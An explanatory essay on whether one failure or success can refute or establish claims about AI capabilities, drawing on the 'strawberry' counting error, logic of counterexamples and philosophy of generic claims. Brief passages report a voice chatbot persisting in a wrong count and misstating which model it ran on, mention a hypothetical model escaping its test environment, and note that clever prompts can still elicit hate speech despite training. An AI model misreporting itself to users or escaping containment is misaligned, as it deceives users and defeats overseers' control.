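# Can a single failure refute a general claim about what AI systems can do?

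## What do people mean when they say an AI can or cannot do something?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system, or a kind of AI system, can or cannot do something, such as "AI can write code" or "chatbots can't reason". People often answer a claim that a system can do something by pointing to one absurd mistake, or a claim that it can't by pointing to one striking success. The most familiar mistake of this kind is from 2024, when the leading chatbots commonly counted two Rs in "strawberry", which has three.

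### The strawberry error

The question of how many Rs are in "strawberry" spread through social media and technology forums around the middle of 2024, according to Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly*. People remembered the chatbots' follow-up replies more than the wrong number itself. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces an exchange in which a user told OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that there were three Rs and spelled the word out. ChatGPT replied that the user had cleverly split the word up and that there were "still just two". The novelist John Scalzi complained that a chatbot would reach the correct number after some work, then give the wrong one again when he repeated the question in the same conversation. A mistake like this is a salient failure, meaning one that attracts attention because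 it is striking, funny or costly, however often it occurs.

The usual explanation starts from the way a chatbot handles text. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Before the model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters (sometimes whole words), and replaces each token with a number. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* that the software for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models of 2024, cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model therefore receives three numbers instead of letters, and the number for "berry" does not show that the token contains two Rs. Developers accept this because predicting text one letter at a time would take many more steps and require far more computing.

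The model can still learn from its training text how each token is spelled, but it has to learn each spelling separately, and variants of a single word can involve many tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, a leading space or a punctuation mark, and for GPT-4 these involve 22 different tokens.

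A language model could in principle count the Rs in a word. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that the number of Rs in a word is the sum of the Rs in its tokens. For "strawberry", that is 0 for "st", 1 for "raw" and 2 for "berry", which makes 3. Since a model has a finite vocabulary of tokens, it could store the count for each one and add them up.

Researchers disagree about why models so often fail to do this. Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. The best model, GPT-4o, got at least one letter count wrong in 17% of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. The models seldom listed a letter that was not in the word, and when a letter occurred twice, they made errors about equally often whether both copies were in the same token or in different ones. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models' difficulty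 is mainly with counting. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) also found that tokenization was only weakly related to success at counting, though long tokens made it harder for models to identify a letter's position in a word.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect on a related task, giving the length of a string. When models answered without working the problem out first, their accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Longer words take more tokens, so length itself may account for some of that fall. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal processing of small models that scored close to chance at counting letters. The researchers could read the right count from the early and middle stages of processing, and they found parts of the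 last stages that suppressed the right answer. Tokens are probably part of the explanation, but the experiments don't support the claim that they are the whole of it.

Newer models mostly count the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. Rabe and colleagues report that by November 2025 the most advanced ones answered correctly when asked directly, but that an extra R or a made-up word could still produce an error. On 28 April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the Rs in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple "how many 'r's in strawberry" test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 correctly answered three, but then answered two for "cranberry", which also has three. Another user was told one, and 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* reports getting that answer repeatedly. Both outlets suggested that OpenAI might have hard-coded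 the answer for "strawberry", but neither could confirm it. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that the AI summary on Google's search page was finding Ps in "Google". These are all single conversations published because they went wrong, so they show that the error still occurs but not how often.

### What stands behind one answer

A chatbot's reply depends on much besides the model, including the wording of the prompt, which is the text the model receives. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), GPT-4 and GPT-4o counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly if the user first asked for a list of the letters in order and then for the number of Rs in the list.

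A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question by chance. At each step the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the chatbot's software usually samples, meaning that it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Google's chatbot Gemini used to display alternative drafts of a reply. One reader of Language Log got the wrong answer, "two", but found the right answer in one of the other drafts. The reader then ran the question again and got "two" in every draft.

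The answer can also depend on the version of the model, since companies sell several models under one name. In Language Log's *AI counting again*, one version of Gemini 2.0 gave two Rs, while another, released under nearly the same name, gave three. Many recent models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the reasoning budget is how much of this the developer or user allows. According to the *Primer*, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of this type, gave the right number for "strawberry" after about 22 seconds.

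Some models can also call other programs, known as tools. A model that can run code does not need to count letters itself, because the code can count them exactly. The harness is the software that gives a model tasks, manages its context (the text available to it) and runs its actions. The background conditions are everything around the model in a test, including the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools and the limits on time and tokens.

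### Seven kinds of claim

"AI can do X" may mean several quite different things, and speakers slide between them without noticing.

In its weakest sense, the claim that AI can do something is an *existential claim*, meaning that at least one case exists. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that is true if it happened once, no matter how many other systems would have failed. A *strict universal claim*, at the other extreme, allows no exceptions. It can be unfavorable to AI, as in "No language model can count letters", or favorable, as in "This model never miscounts".

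A *rate claim* gives a frequency over some range of tasks. For example, in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, GPT-4o counted every letter correctly in 83% of the words. A word was marked wrong if even one letter was miscounted, so the share of individual letters that the model counted correctly must have been higher.

Most everyday talk uses none of these forms. "AI can code" is a *generic claim*, a generalisation that states no quantity and tolerates exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" is another, and a three-legged dog does not make it false. Generic claims are convenient because nobody has to commit to a number, but that also makes them hard to test.

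A *comparative claim* measures the system against something else, usually people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". Such a claim needs a shared test, and the choice of test can determine the result. The essay in The Yale Review objects that such comparisons rest on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) rather than on long observation in real settings.

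*Claims about mechanism* concern how a system arrives at its answers. "It has learned to add" is one such claim if it means that the system carries out addition rather than recalling memorised sums. Either method can produce a right answer. People often make negative claims of this type about "strawberry". Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, describes a common defence of chatbots, which holds that tokens give a model no access to individual letters, so its wrong count is no more surprising than its inability to fry an egg. Datta and colleagues tested this kind of claim in small models and found that the models contained information about the letters but still gave wrong answers. This complicates the defence, at least for the models they studied.

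Lastly, *claims about the future* include systems that nobody has built yet. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". This is also a strict universal claim, and it includes a mechanism (training on language alone), so one sentence can belong to several of these kinds.

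People misunderstand each other when the speaker and the listener have different kinds of claim in mind. Suppose an engineer says that a model can count letters, meaning that she has seen it do so. Her colleague takes her to mean that he can rely on it, which is closer to a claim that the model succeeds at a high rate. When it gives him a wrong answer, he thinks she misled him.

### Which system, under which conditions, how reliably?

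Even when the kind of claim is clear, speakers tend to leave out the details that would let anyone check it.

When people say an AI can or cannot do something, they often leave out which system they mean. In a video that circulated in September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode counted three Es in "seventeen", which has four, and kept to that number through several corrections. It had also just told the user that its underlying model was GPT-6. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's reply that voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. The clip was therefore good evidence about ChatGPT's voice mode, the product people actually talk to, but not about GPT-6. Landymore fairly asks how many users know that such hand-offs exist. The word "AI" is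 even less specific, since it can mean anything from one chatbot to every program ever given that label.

Such claims also leave out the conditions. Larni and colleagues found an exception to the natural expectation that a model does better with more room to reason. They asked Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, whether strings of letters read the same backwards. With four worked examples in the prompt, it was right 95.2% of the time when it answered directly and 88.6% of the time with its reasoning mode on. A statement of how often this model gets palindromes right is therefore incomplete without the reasoning setting.

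Claims that an AI can or cannot do something also leave out how reliably it does it. In the same study, three sizes of another model, Qwen3.5, gave the length of a string correctly in 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of cases, from smallest to largest. These figures don't settle whether the smallest model can count characters, because the word "can" doesn't specify a success rate, and philosophers have no agreed account of what an ability requires. A 70% success rate may be plenty for a party game, but 95.8% is too low for checking the length of passwords.

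### Which claims could the strawberry error be about?

People who shared the error in 2024 rarely said what they thought it showed. One person posted the screenshot as something to show "everyone who tells me they're using AI for anything", using it against a very broad generic claim, roughly that AI is fit for use. In the comments under the Language Log post, one reader argued that language models have no mechanism for representing knowledge. Another wrote that there was "literally no possible way" for the chatbot to learn to do better, which is a claim about the future.

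The error could also be about a narrower claim, such as the strict universal claim that a certain version of ChatGPT never miscounts the letters of an everyday word, or a claim about how often it does so under a particular prompt. It could be about the comparative claim that ChatGPT counts as well as a child who has learned to read, or the claim that the model has learned how its own tokens are spelled. Logically, a single wrong answer can overturn some of these claims but not others. The existential claim that ChatGPT has at some time counted the Rs correctly is about other occasions, and one reader in the same comment thread mentioned that ChatGPT had given the right number.

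## Which general claims can one counterexample refute?

Whether a single case can refute a claim depends on the claim's logical form. The philosopher Karl Popper (1959) argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that one observation can contradict a universal statement, but no number of observations can prove one. For example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, even if someone has already seen ten thousand white ones.

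### The logic of a counterexample

A strict universal claim has the form "all A are B". Logicians write this as ∀x (Ax → Bx), meaning that for every x, if x is an A, then x is a B. A counterexample is a particular thing c that is an A but not a B, or Ac ∧ ¬Bc. If the universal claim were true, c would have to be a B, because it is an A. Since c isn't a B, the claim is false.

An existential claim, "some A is B", has the form ∃x (Ax ∧ Bx), meaning at least one x is both. The same c does not refute this claim, because some other A may be a B. Refuting it requires showing that no A is a B, or ∀x (Ax → ¬Bx), which is itself a universal claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in a particular place doesn't establish that there are none elsewhere. An existential claim is easy to refute only when someone can check every case,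 as with "one of these five models answered correctly this morning".

Denying a universal claim means asserting an existential one, and vice versa. If it is false that all A are B, then some A is not B. A miscount that refutes "this model never miscounts" therefore also proves that the model has miscounted at least once.

A universal claim can also be true only because there are no cases it covers. Stove (1978), in *Popper on Scientific Statements*, points out that "there are no non-black ravens" and "there are no black ravens" would both be true if there were no ravens. Similarly, "this model has never made a mistake in Etruscan" is true of a model that nobody has asked about Etruscan, so the absence of a counterexample means little unless people have looked for one.

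Some philosophers object that refutation isn't purely logical either. When scientists give up a theory after a failed experiment, they assume that the experiment would fail again, which goes beyond what they have observed. Popper anticipated the objection and replied that his asymmetry concerned only the logical form of the statements. The objection has little force against a claim such as "this model never errs", because one error makes the claim false even if the model never errs again. Repeating the test still helps to check that the first observation was sound.

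### James's white crow

Decades before Popper, the American philosopher and psychologist William James wrote in his *1896 Society for Psychical Research President's Address* that to upset the law that all crows are black, "it is enough if you prove one single crow to ...".

James was arguing against the belief that people can know only what reaches them through the ordinary senses. His white crow was a medium, Mrs. Piper, who he believed showed knowledge in her trances that she could not have gained that way. He thought her case was enough to refute the belief by itself. He compared the society's other evidence for telepathy to rumours about a businessman's credit, which together weaken the presumption that he is sound, though no single rumour proves him unsound.

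James's inference is valid, but most scientists do not believe in telepathy. They doubt that his counterexample was genuine. James knew that sceptics would sooner call the mediums deceivers than accept telepathy, and his own address gives a reason for caution. Another medium, Eusapia Paladino, had convinced some of the society's investigators, but their conclusions "melted away" when they observed her for longer in Cambridge.

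An argument from one counterexample depends entirely on that one observation. A screenshot of a chatbot's mistake may be forged, or it may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for a wrong answer. The counterexample must also be covered by the claim. ChatGPT's miscount of the Es in "seventeen" came from an older model, so it doesn't refute a claim about GPT-6.

### One failure against eight claims

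One counterexample refutes a strict universal claim. For example, one verified success refutes "No model can do X," and one error refutes "This model never errs."

One counterexample can also refute the claim "This system cannot leave its test environment." A test environment is a closed-off set of machines where developers can run a model without its actions affecting anything outside. "Cannot" is a stronger claim than "has not", but one escape refutes both, because whatever has happened must have been possible. A thousand runs without an escape don't prove that the system cannot escape. Many safety guarantees have this form. It is reasonable to give a single failure great weight against them, however rare it is, because they rule out any failure.

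The table applies one imagined failure to each kind of claim. Somebody asks a model, M, to add 4,817 and 2,596, and M answers 7,403. The correct sum is 7,413. Nobody disputes the record or which model gave the answer.

| Kind of claim | Example | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | "Some model can add four-digit numbers." | Not refuted | Another model may have succeeded, or M on another occasion. |
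| Strict universal, favourable | "M never gets a four-digit sum wrong." | Refuted | The claim allows no exceptions, and this is one. |
| Strict universal, unfavourable | "No model can add four-digit numbers." | Neither refuted nor proved | The failure fits the claim, but one success elsewhere would still refute it. |
| Rate | "M gets 99% of four-digit sums right." | Not refuted | At that rate, M should make about one error in a hundred sums. |
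| Generic | "AI can do arithmetic." | Not refuted | The claim tolerates exceptions. |
| Comparative | "M adds more accurately than most adults." | Not refuted | Adults make mistakes too, so the claim depends on how often each side errs. |
| Mechanism | "M adds column by column." | Not refuted | A person who adds by columns and forgets a carry can get the same wrong answer. |
| Future | "No leading model in 2030 will get such a sum wrong." | Not refuted | The claim is about later models. |

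Small changes of wording can move a claim from one row to another. M's answer is what column addition gives if one forgets to carry the 1 from 7 + 6 = 13, so the failure is compatible with the claim about mechanism. If the claim were that M never slips when doing column addition, the same answer would refute it. A rate claim also becomes a strict universal claim when the rate is 100%. At any lower rate, one error is weak evidence against the claim, and judging the rate requires a sample.

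The generic row needs more explanation, since most everyday claims about AI belong there.

### Why "ducks lay eggs" survives its exceptions

The generic claim "ducks lay eggs" is true, although male ducks don't. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is also true, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, so finding one without the virus doesn't refute the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* contrasts these with generic claims that are false even though most cases fit them. For example, "books are paperbacks" is false, although more than 80% of books are paperbacks. A generic claim therefore can't be shorthand for "all" or "most", and it is hard to say what would make one false.

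One family of theories explains generic claims by what is normal. On this view, "Dogs have four legs" is true because every dog would have four legs if nothing abnormal, such as an accident or a birth defect, had happened to it. The view suits many claims about ability, since "M can add" might mean that M adds correctly when nothing interferes. It doesn't suit the claim about mosquitoes, because carrying the virus is not normal for a mosquito.

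The linguist Ariel Cohen proposed that a generic claim can be true in two ways. A randomly chosen member of the kind may be more likely than not to have the property, or it may be more likely to have the property than a member of some comparable kind. The claim about mosquitoes is true in the second way, since a mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than an insect picked at random. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie objected that if fleas carried the virus more often than mosquitoes and came to outnumber all other insects, the claim about mosquitoes would become false on Cohen's account, although people could still catch the virus from a mosquito.

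In her own account, published in 2008, Leslie holds that the number of cases required depends on the property:

- Some properties belong to a dimension on which we expect a kind of thing to have a characteristic trait, such as how an animal reproduces. Here it is enough that some members have the property, as with ducks and eggs. For artefacts, the property must be the function or purpose of the kind.
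- For a striking property, such as a danger, it is enough that some members have it and the others are disposed to have it. This covers the mosquitoes.
- For any other property, almost all members must have it.

Leslie adds the condition that exceptions must lack the property without having a rival property instead. "Ducks lay eggs" meets this condition because male ducks don't lay eggs but don't bear live young either. "Books are paperbacks" is false because the other books are hardbacks, and being a hardback is a rival property.

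Leslie's examples are not about AI, but chatbots are artefacts, and her account gives plausible results for them. "Chatbots answer questions" would be true because that is what chatbots are for, and a chatbot that crashed would not refute it. "Chatbots invent references" would be a claim about a striking property, so a few notorious cases could make it true, provided that other chatbots are disposed to do the same. A user who received a list of genuine references would not have refuted it. One salient failure may therefore do much to establish an unfavourable generic claim, which a single success can't then refute.

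*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, a registered report of 2026, describes an evolutionary explanation for this readiness to generalise about dangers: failing to avoid a harmful kind of thing does more harm than avoiding a harmless one. But the effect may be weaker than theorists assumed. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) ran three preregistered experiments and found that people were more willing to endorse a generic claim about a dangerous property, but that earlier work had probably overestimated the difference. In another experiment, reported in *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, adults accepted statements like "sharks attack people", which philosophers treat as plainly true, 77% of the time, compared with 85% for statements like "ducks lay eggs" and 96% for statements like "tigers have stripes".

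### Weak evidence in, strong conclusions out

When people hear a generic claim about a group, they assume it is true of more members than they would require to accept the claim themselves. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) showed this in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, using invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

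The researchers told participants about the animals of a remote island and randomly assigned each person to one of two tasks. In one task, participants read a generic claim, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches had purple feathers. In the other, participants learned the percentage (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) and judged whether the generic claim was true.

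Participants who read the generic claim estimated on average that about 95% of the animals had the property. In the true-or-false task, the average score was about 70%. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, explain that a participant's score was the average of all the percentages at which they answered "true", not the percentage at which they began to accept the claim. Someone who answered "true" at 50%, 70% and 90% would score 70, despite accepting the claim when half of the animals were exceptions. Someone who answered "true" at every level would score 50. Many participants accepted generic claims at 10% or 30%.

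The scoring also makes a gap between the tasks more likely, because nobody who accepted even one claim in the true-or-false task could score above 90. But the scoring can't explain the whole result, because the average scores in the two tasks were equivalent when Cimpian and colleagues used sentences with "most", such as "Most morseths have silver fur".

Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults and added a 100% level to the true-or-false task. The gap between the two averages was again large, at about two standard deviations. In another study with 213 adults, half of the participants read about unfamiliar groups of people instead of animals, and the gap was no different. Nobody in these experiments judged claims about AI. The effect probably extends to chatbots, since it carried over from animals to people, but this is a guess.

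Researchers disagree about the cause. Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz propose that people confuse how typical a property is of a kind with how common it is. Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman propose instead that a generic claim conveys that a property is more common than some unspecified threshold. On their account, listeners usually assume that the threshold is high, unless what they know about the property suggests otherwise. Speakers use the generic claim whenever it would bring a listener's estimate closer to the truth, so they can improve the estimate and still leave it too high.

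### A common stalemate

Suppose Ana has watched a chatbot solve dozens of sums and says, "AI can do arithmetic." Ben takes her to mean that AI gets sums right practically every time, so he sends her a screenshot of one it got wrong. Ana replies that of course it makes occasional mistakes, and Ben thinks she is changing her claim. She may be, since people do retreat from claims they can no longer defend. But she may have meant the weaker claim all along, while Ben honestly heard the stronger one. In that case, he has refuted a strict universal claim that she never made.

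The experiments with invented animals explain only part of this, because one failure doesn't refute an estimate of 95% or a claim of "nearly always". Ben must also have treated "nearly all" as "all", and other findings suggest that people do this easily. In *Do Ducks Lay Eggs?*, Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues found that people often accept even "all ducks lay eggs", though less often than "ducks lay eggs". They know that most ducks don't lay eggs, so they seem to be treating the universal sentence as a generic one.

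Drawing attention to exceptions can push people towards the strict reading. *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning* reports a side study in which 44 first-year psychology students judged whether "If it is a bird, then it can fly" was true or false, after being told to bear in mind that ostriches and penguins are birds that can't fly. Thirty-eight judged it false. The study was small and had no comparison group, and an "if … then" sentence may invite a stricter reading than "birds can fly". Still, a screenshot of a failure affects Ana's claim in roughly the same way, by making an exception prominent just as the listener is deciding what the claim meant.

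The same stalemate can arise with an unfavourable claim. Ana says, "Chatbots make things up," and Ben responds by citing a conversation in which everything the chatbot said was accurate.

Ana could have avoided the argument by reporting what happened: "It correctly answered 48 of the 50 sums I tried." Past-tense statements like this may be more persuasive than one would expect. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants took generic scientific conclusions to apply more broadly than past-tense ones, but found the past-tense ones more credible.

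### Does a claim that tolerates exceptions say anything?

Ben could fairly object that a claim no failure can refute is empty. If every wrong sum counted as an exception, "AI can do arithmetic" would be true even if AI got every sum wrong.

The complaint confuses tolerating any single exception with tolerating any pattern of exceptions. "Tigers don't have stripes" is a generic claim, and it is false. Even the most permissive theories have to account for that. Rachel Sterken, for example, has argued that the strength of a generic claim varies with context and the speaker's intention. "Cats are black" might require all cats to be black when parents are teaching a child about cats, but only some when a pupil is listing the colours cats come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this risks making generic claims too flexible, because some are plainly false whatever the speaker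 intends.

A generic claim may also be about something other than how many things have a property. In *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, Lemeire argues that scientific generalisations such as "sound waves carry gravitational mass" have their own characteristic meaning, even though they don't specify a quantity. On such a view, evidence about why things of a kind have a property can matter as much as how many of them have it.

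Widespread failure would be the most obvious evidence against "language models can add four-digit numbers". A few infected mosquitoes are enough to make "mosquitoes carry the virus" true because carrying a virus is a striking property. Adding is hardly striking, so a few successes among many failures would not make the claim about language models true. Ordinary speakers also treat frequency as relevant. The participants studied by Cella and colleagues were much more likely to call a generic claim about animals true when more of the animals had the property.

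The circumstances of a failure also matter. If the claim is about what models do under normal conditions, a wrong sum counts more against it when the model had a clear question and ample time than when its answer was cut off, because the speaker can blame the test conditions only in the second case. Repeated failures under good conditions cast serious doubt on the claim, even on the normality account.

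On Leslie's account, an exception is more damaging to a generic claim if it shows an opposing property than if it merely lacks the claimed one. Take the claim "chatbots refuse to help burglars". A few chatbots that explained how to pick a lock would count much more against it than many that replied with an error message. It is less clear whether a generic claim is true when all the successes come from one part of the kind, as with "models can add" if only the largest models could. Cohen's theory makes such a claim false. His example is "bees are sterile", which is false because queen bees aren't, even though most bees are. But in experiments, adults have readily accepted generic claims about properties found in only one part of a kind.

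For some claims about AI, people lack access to the facts they would need to gather all this evidence. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that claims that language models reason don't meet Popper's requirement that scientific claims be refutable. Outsiders can't search the training data to check whether it already contained a supposedly new result. Companies keep updating their models, so nobody can be sure of repeating a test. Researchers seldom report failed attempts or publish the full conversation, which would show how much they contributed to the result. Mossel asks researchers to release the training code, the data, the model and the transcript.

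His complaint is about secrecy, and it would apply equally to a strict universal claim that nobody could check. He also overstates it. He cites an experiment in which models' scores collapsed when the names or numbers in school mathematics problems were changed, which he takes as evidence that the models were retrieving answers instead of reasoning. If that result counts against "language models reason", evidence can count against the claim even while the training data stay secret. But this evidence is a pattern across many altered problems, and no single wrong answer would have been enough.

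Ben can therefore ask Ana what pattern of failures would change her mind. She might say that she would give up "AI can do arithmetic" if the leading chatbots got a tenth of ordinary sums wrong. Ben could then test her claim, though he would need more than one sum. If she can't name any result that would change her mind, he is right to complain that her claim is empty.

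## What does one success prove?

A single verified success refutes the claim that no model can do something, however many failures follow. People call such a success an existence proof because it shows that something is possible. But it shows only what that system could do under the conditions of that run, which may have included an expert's instructions, a large computing budget and fifty earlier attempts.

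People can read too much into a success because "can" is ambiguous. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, accept that in one sense a model must be able to do whatever it has just done. In that sense, a beginner at darts who hits the bullseye was able to hit it. But someone choosing a darts team wants to know whether the beginner would hit it again, and people who ask what a model can do usually want to know whether it would succeed again. Harding and Sharadin develop an account of this second kind of ability by starting with an obviously bad test and fixing it.

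### A program that guesses

A bad test of an ability gives a model one query under one set of background conditions. The tester concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks the ability if it fails. People who argue from a single screenshot reason this way.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate what is wrong with the test by imagining a program called UNIFORM, which ignores the user's input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM will begin its reply to 23 + 34 with "57" about once in 100,000 tries. It could also produce anything a real language model has written, including a proof of a famous theorem. But it can't add or do mathematics in any useful sense, and Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few claims of ability are true of it.

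The more reliably a model succeeds over a range of suitable queries, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability being tested.

A single success is stronger evidence when it is harder to achieve by chance. A coin toss gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so one right answer is almost worthless as evidence. But UNIFORM would produce a particular 20-token answer only once in 10^100 tries, so blind guessing is not a plausible explanation for a long, correct proof. The model may still have found, by luck, an approach that it would miss on most other attempts.

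Harding and Sharadin add that the required reliability depends on the ability. For a harmful ability, such as writing hate speech, a single set of circumstances that brings it out may be enough to cause concern. Nobody would say that a model can add if it got one sum in a million right. But if a chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon in one reply out of a million, a service that sends a hundred million replies a day would send out those instructions a hundred times a day, and one recipient might be enough to cause a disaster. Likelihood still matters a little, because UNIFORM could also produce the instructions, but so rarely that nobody needs to worry.

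### Reliable success under some conditions

Reliability under one set of conditions doesn't fully define ability either, because a bad prompt can make a capable model fail repeatedly. Harding and Sharadin next consider what they call the orthodox analysis, which they think most people who build and test models have in mind. On this analysis, a model can do X if and only if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across the queries.

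On this analysis, one success doesn't prove that a model has an ability, because having the ability requires succeeding on many queries under the same conditions. Failure with one prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability either, since another prompt might work.

Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model replies "57", which is the right sum, but it has only followed an instruction. The user could also tell it to output a random number between 50 and 60, whatever the question, and the number could happen to be 57.

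The orthodox analysis might exclude these single cases as unreliable, but a tester could produce the same kind of success reliably. Software could work out each sum and put the answer in the prompt, such as "output 57" for 23 + 34 or "output 91" for 52 + 39. The model would then give the right answer nearly every time, so the orthodox analysis implies that any model that can copy a number can add.

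Memorisation causes the same problem without any deliberate trickery. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. GPT-4 would reliably score high on those questions, but that wouldn't show it could reason about causes.

### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions under which outputs best explained as attempts at X reliably succeed across the queries. They do not assume that models have intentions, and they say that their account does not depend on the word "trying".

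To find out whether an output is an attempt, a tester can change the input in two ways and see what happens:

- Change something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24. If the model is adding, its answer should change.
- Change something that doesn't matter, such as "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the model is adding, its answer should stay the same.

The model told to output 57 would still output 57 if the question changed from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, so it was not trying to add. The model told to pick a random number was not trying to add either, because its answer would probably change when only the wording changed. A model can also try to add and get the wrong answer. It may be doing this if it consistently answers 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, however the user phrases the question.

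An evaluator who follows this account runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that are not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one of those sets. Suppose a model refuses to answer 20 of 100 sums, attempts the other 80, and gets 76 right. Its raw score is 76%, but it succeeded in 95% of its attempts.

The account also helps explain why one harmful output can be so informative. Training chatbots on people's judgements of their replies makes them produce hate speech much less often, though a clever prompt can still elicit it. Harding and Sharadin think that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to produce hate speech, and leaves intact its ability to succeed when it tries. If so, a model that refuses a thousand requests may still have the ability, and getting it to produce hate speech once is good evidence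 that it does.

Critics could object that discarding outputs hides a model's failures. If a model's answers to long sums are erratic, the tester may decide that they aren't attempts at addition, when the more obvious conclusion is that the model can't add long numbers. At the extreme, a tester could discard 95 outputs out of 100 and report perfect success on the other five. Harding and Sharadin try to limit this by asking evaluators to decide in advance what counts as an attempt, and they warn against claiming an ability when the model attempts the task on only a narrow range of queries. They also recommend reporting how often the model attempts the task if users care about what it will do in practice. They don't specify how many discarded outputs would be too many.

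The test is also hard to apply to some tasks. Almost any change to a text changes its correct translation, so a tester may find no irrelevant change to make. It is unclear how much rewording turns a memorised question into a new one. And if two abilities always lead to the same outputs, testers cannot distinguish them by outputs alone. Harding and Sharadin's possible example is real understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. They concede these problems and suggest that researchers may have to examine what happens inside the model.

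Philosophers have long raised another difficulty for accounts of human ability that depend on trying. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could make a model try to produce hate speech. It would be natural to say the training had removed the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could amend the account so that a model has the ability only if some action it is reasonably likely to take would lead to success.

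Some machine-learning researchers define capability without referring to "trying". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average performance over a range of queries and prompts is well above a baseline and robust to small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of solving the task, to distinguish a stable capability from "lucky guesses". Both definitions are easier to apply than Harding and Sharadin's, but a model that had memorised the answers thoroughly could satisfy either. Under all three definitions, one correct output is not enough. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes this explicit by defining capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items.

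### What else could explain a success?

Before treating one success as evidence of an ability, people need to rule out at least five other explanations: luck, a memorised answer, hints from the user, failed attempts that nobody reported, and a mistake in checking the result.

GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning* gives an example of luck. The project, which analyses news coverage, showed a model a picture from a Russian news broadcast about the sabotage of the Nord Stream pipelines. The model connected it with "Bolshaya igra", or the Great Game, which it described as a Russian theory of a long struggle with the West. One AI researcher took this for a faint sign of general intelligence. When the project repeated the request, the model treated "Bolshaya igra" as the name of a website. On the third run, it correctly explained that the picture came from a television show of that name.

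The GDELT Project recommends running a surprising result three to five times and crediting the model with an ability only if most of the runs succeed. This is sensible for judging what the model can do reliably, but too strict when the output is valuable in itself, because a valid proof remains valid even if every other attempt failed.

Memorised answers are harder to rule out. Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap* (2026) that even if outsiders could search companies' training data, they might miss a supposed discovery that was already there in another language or formulation.

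Hints can be just as hard to trace. Mossel notes that many chatbots keep summaries of earlier chats, so even a published transcript of the successful chat may leave out a hint the user gave the day before.

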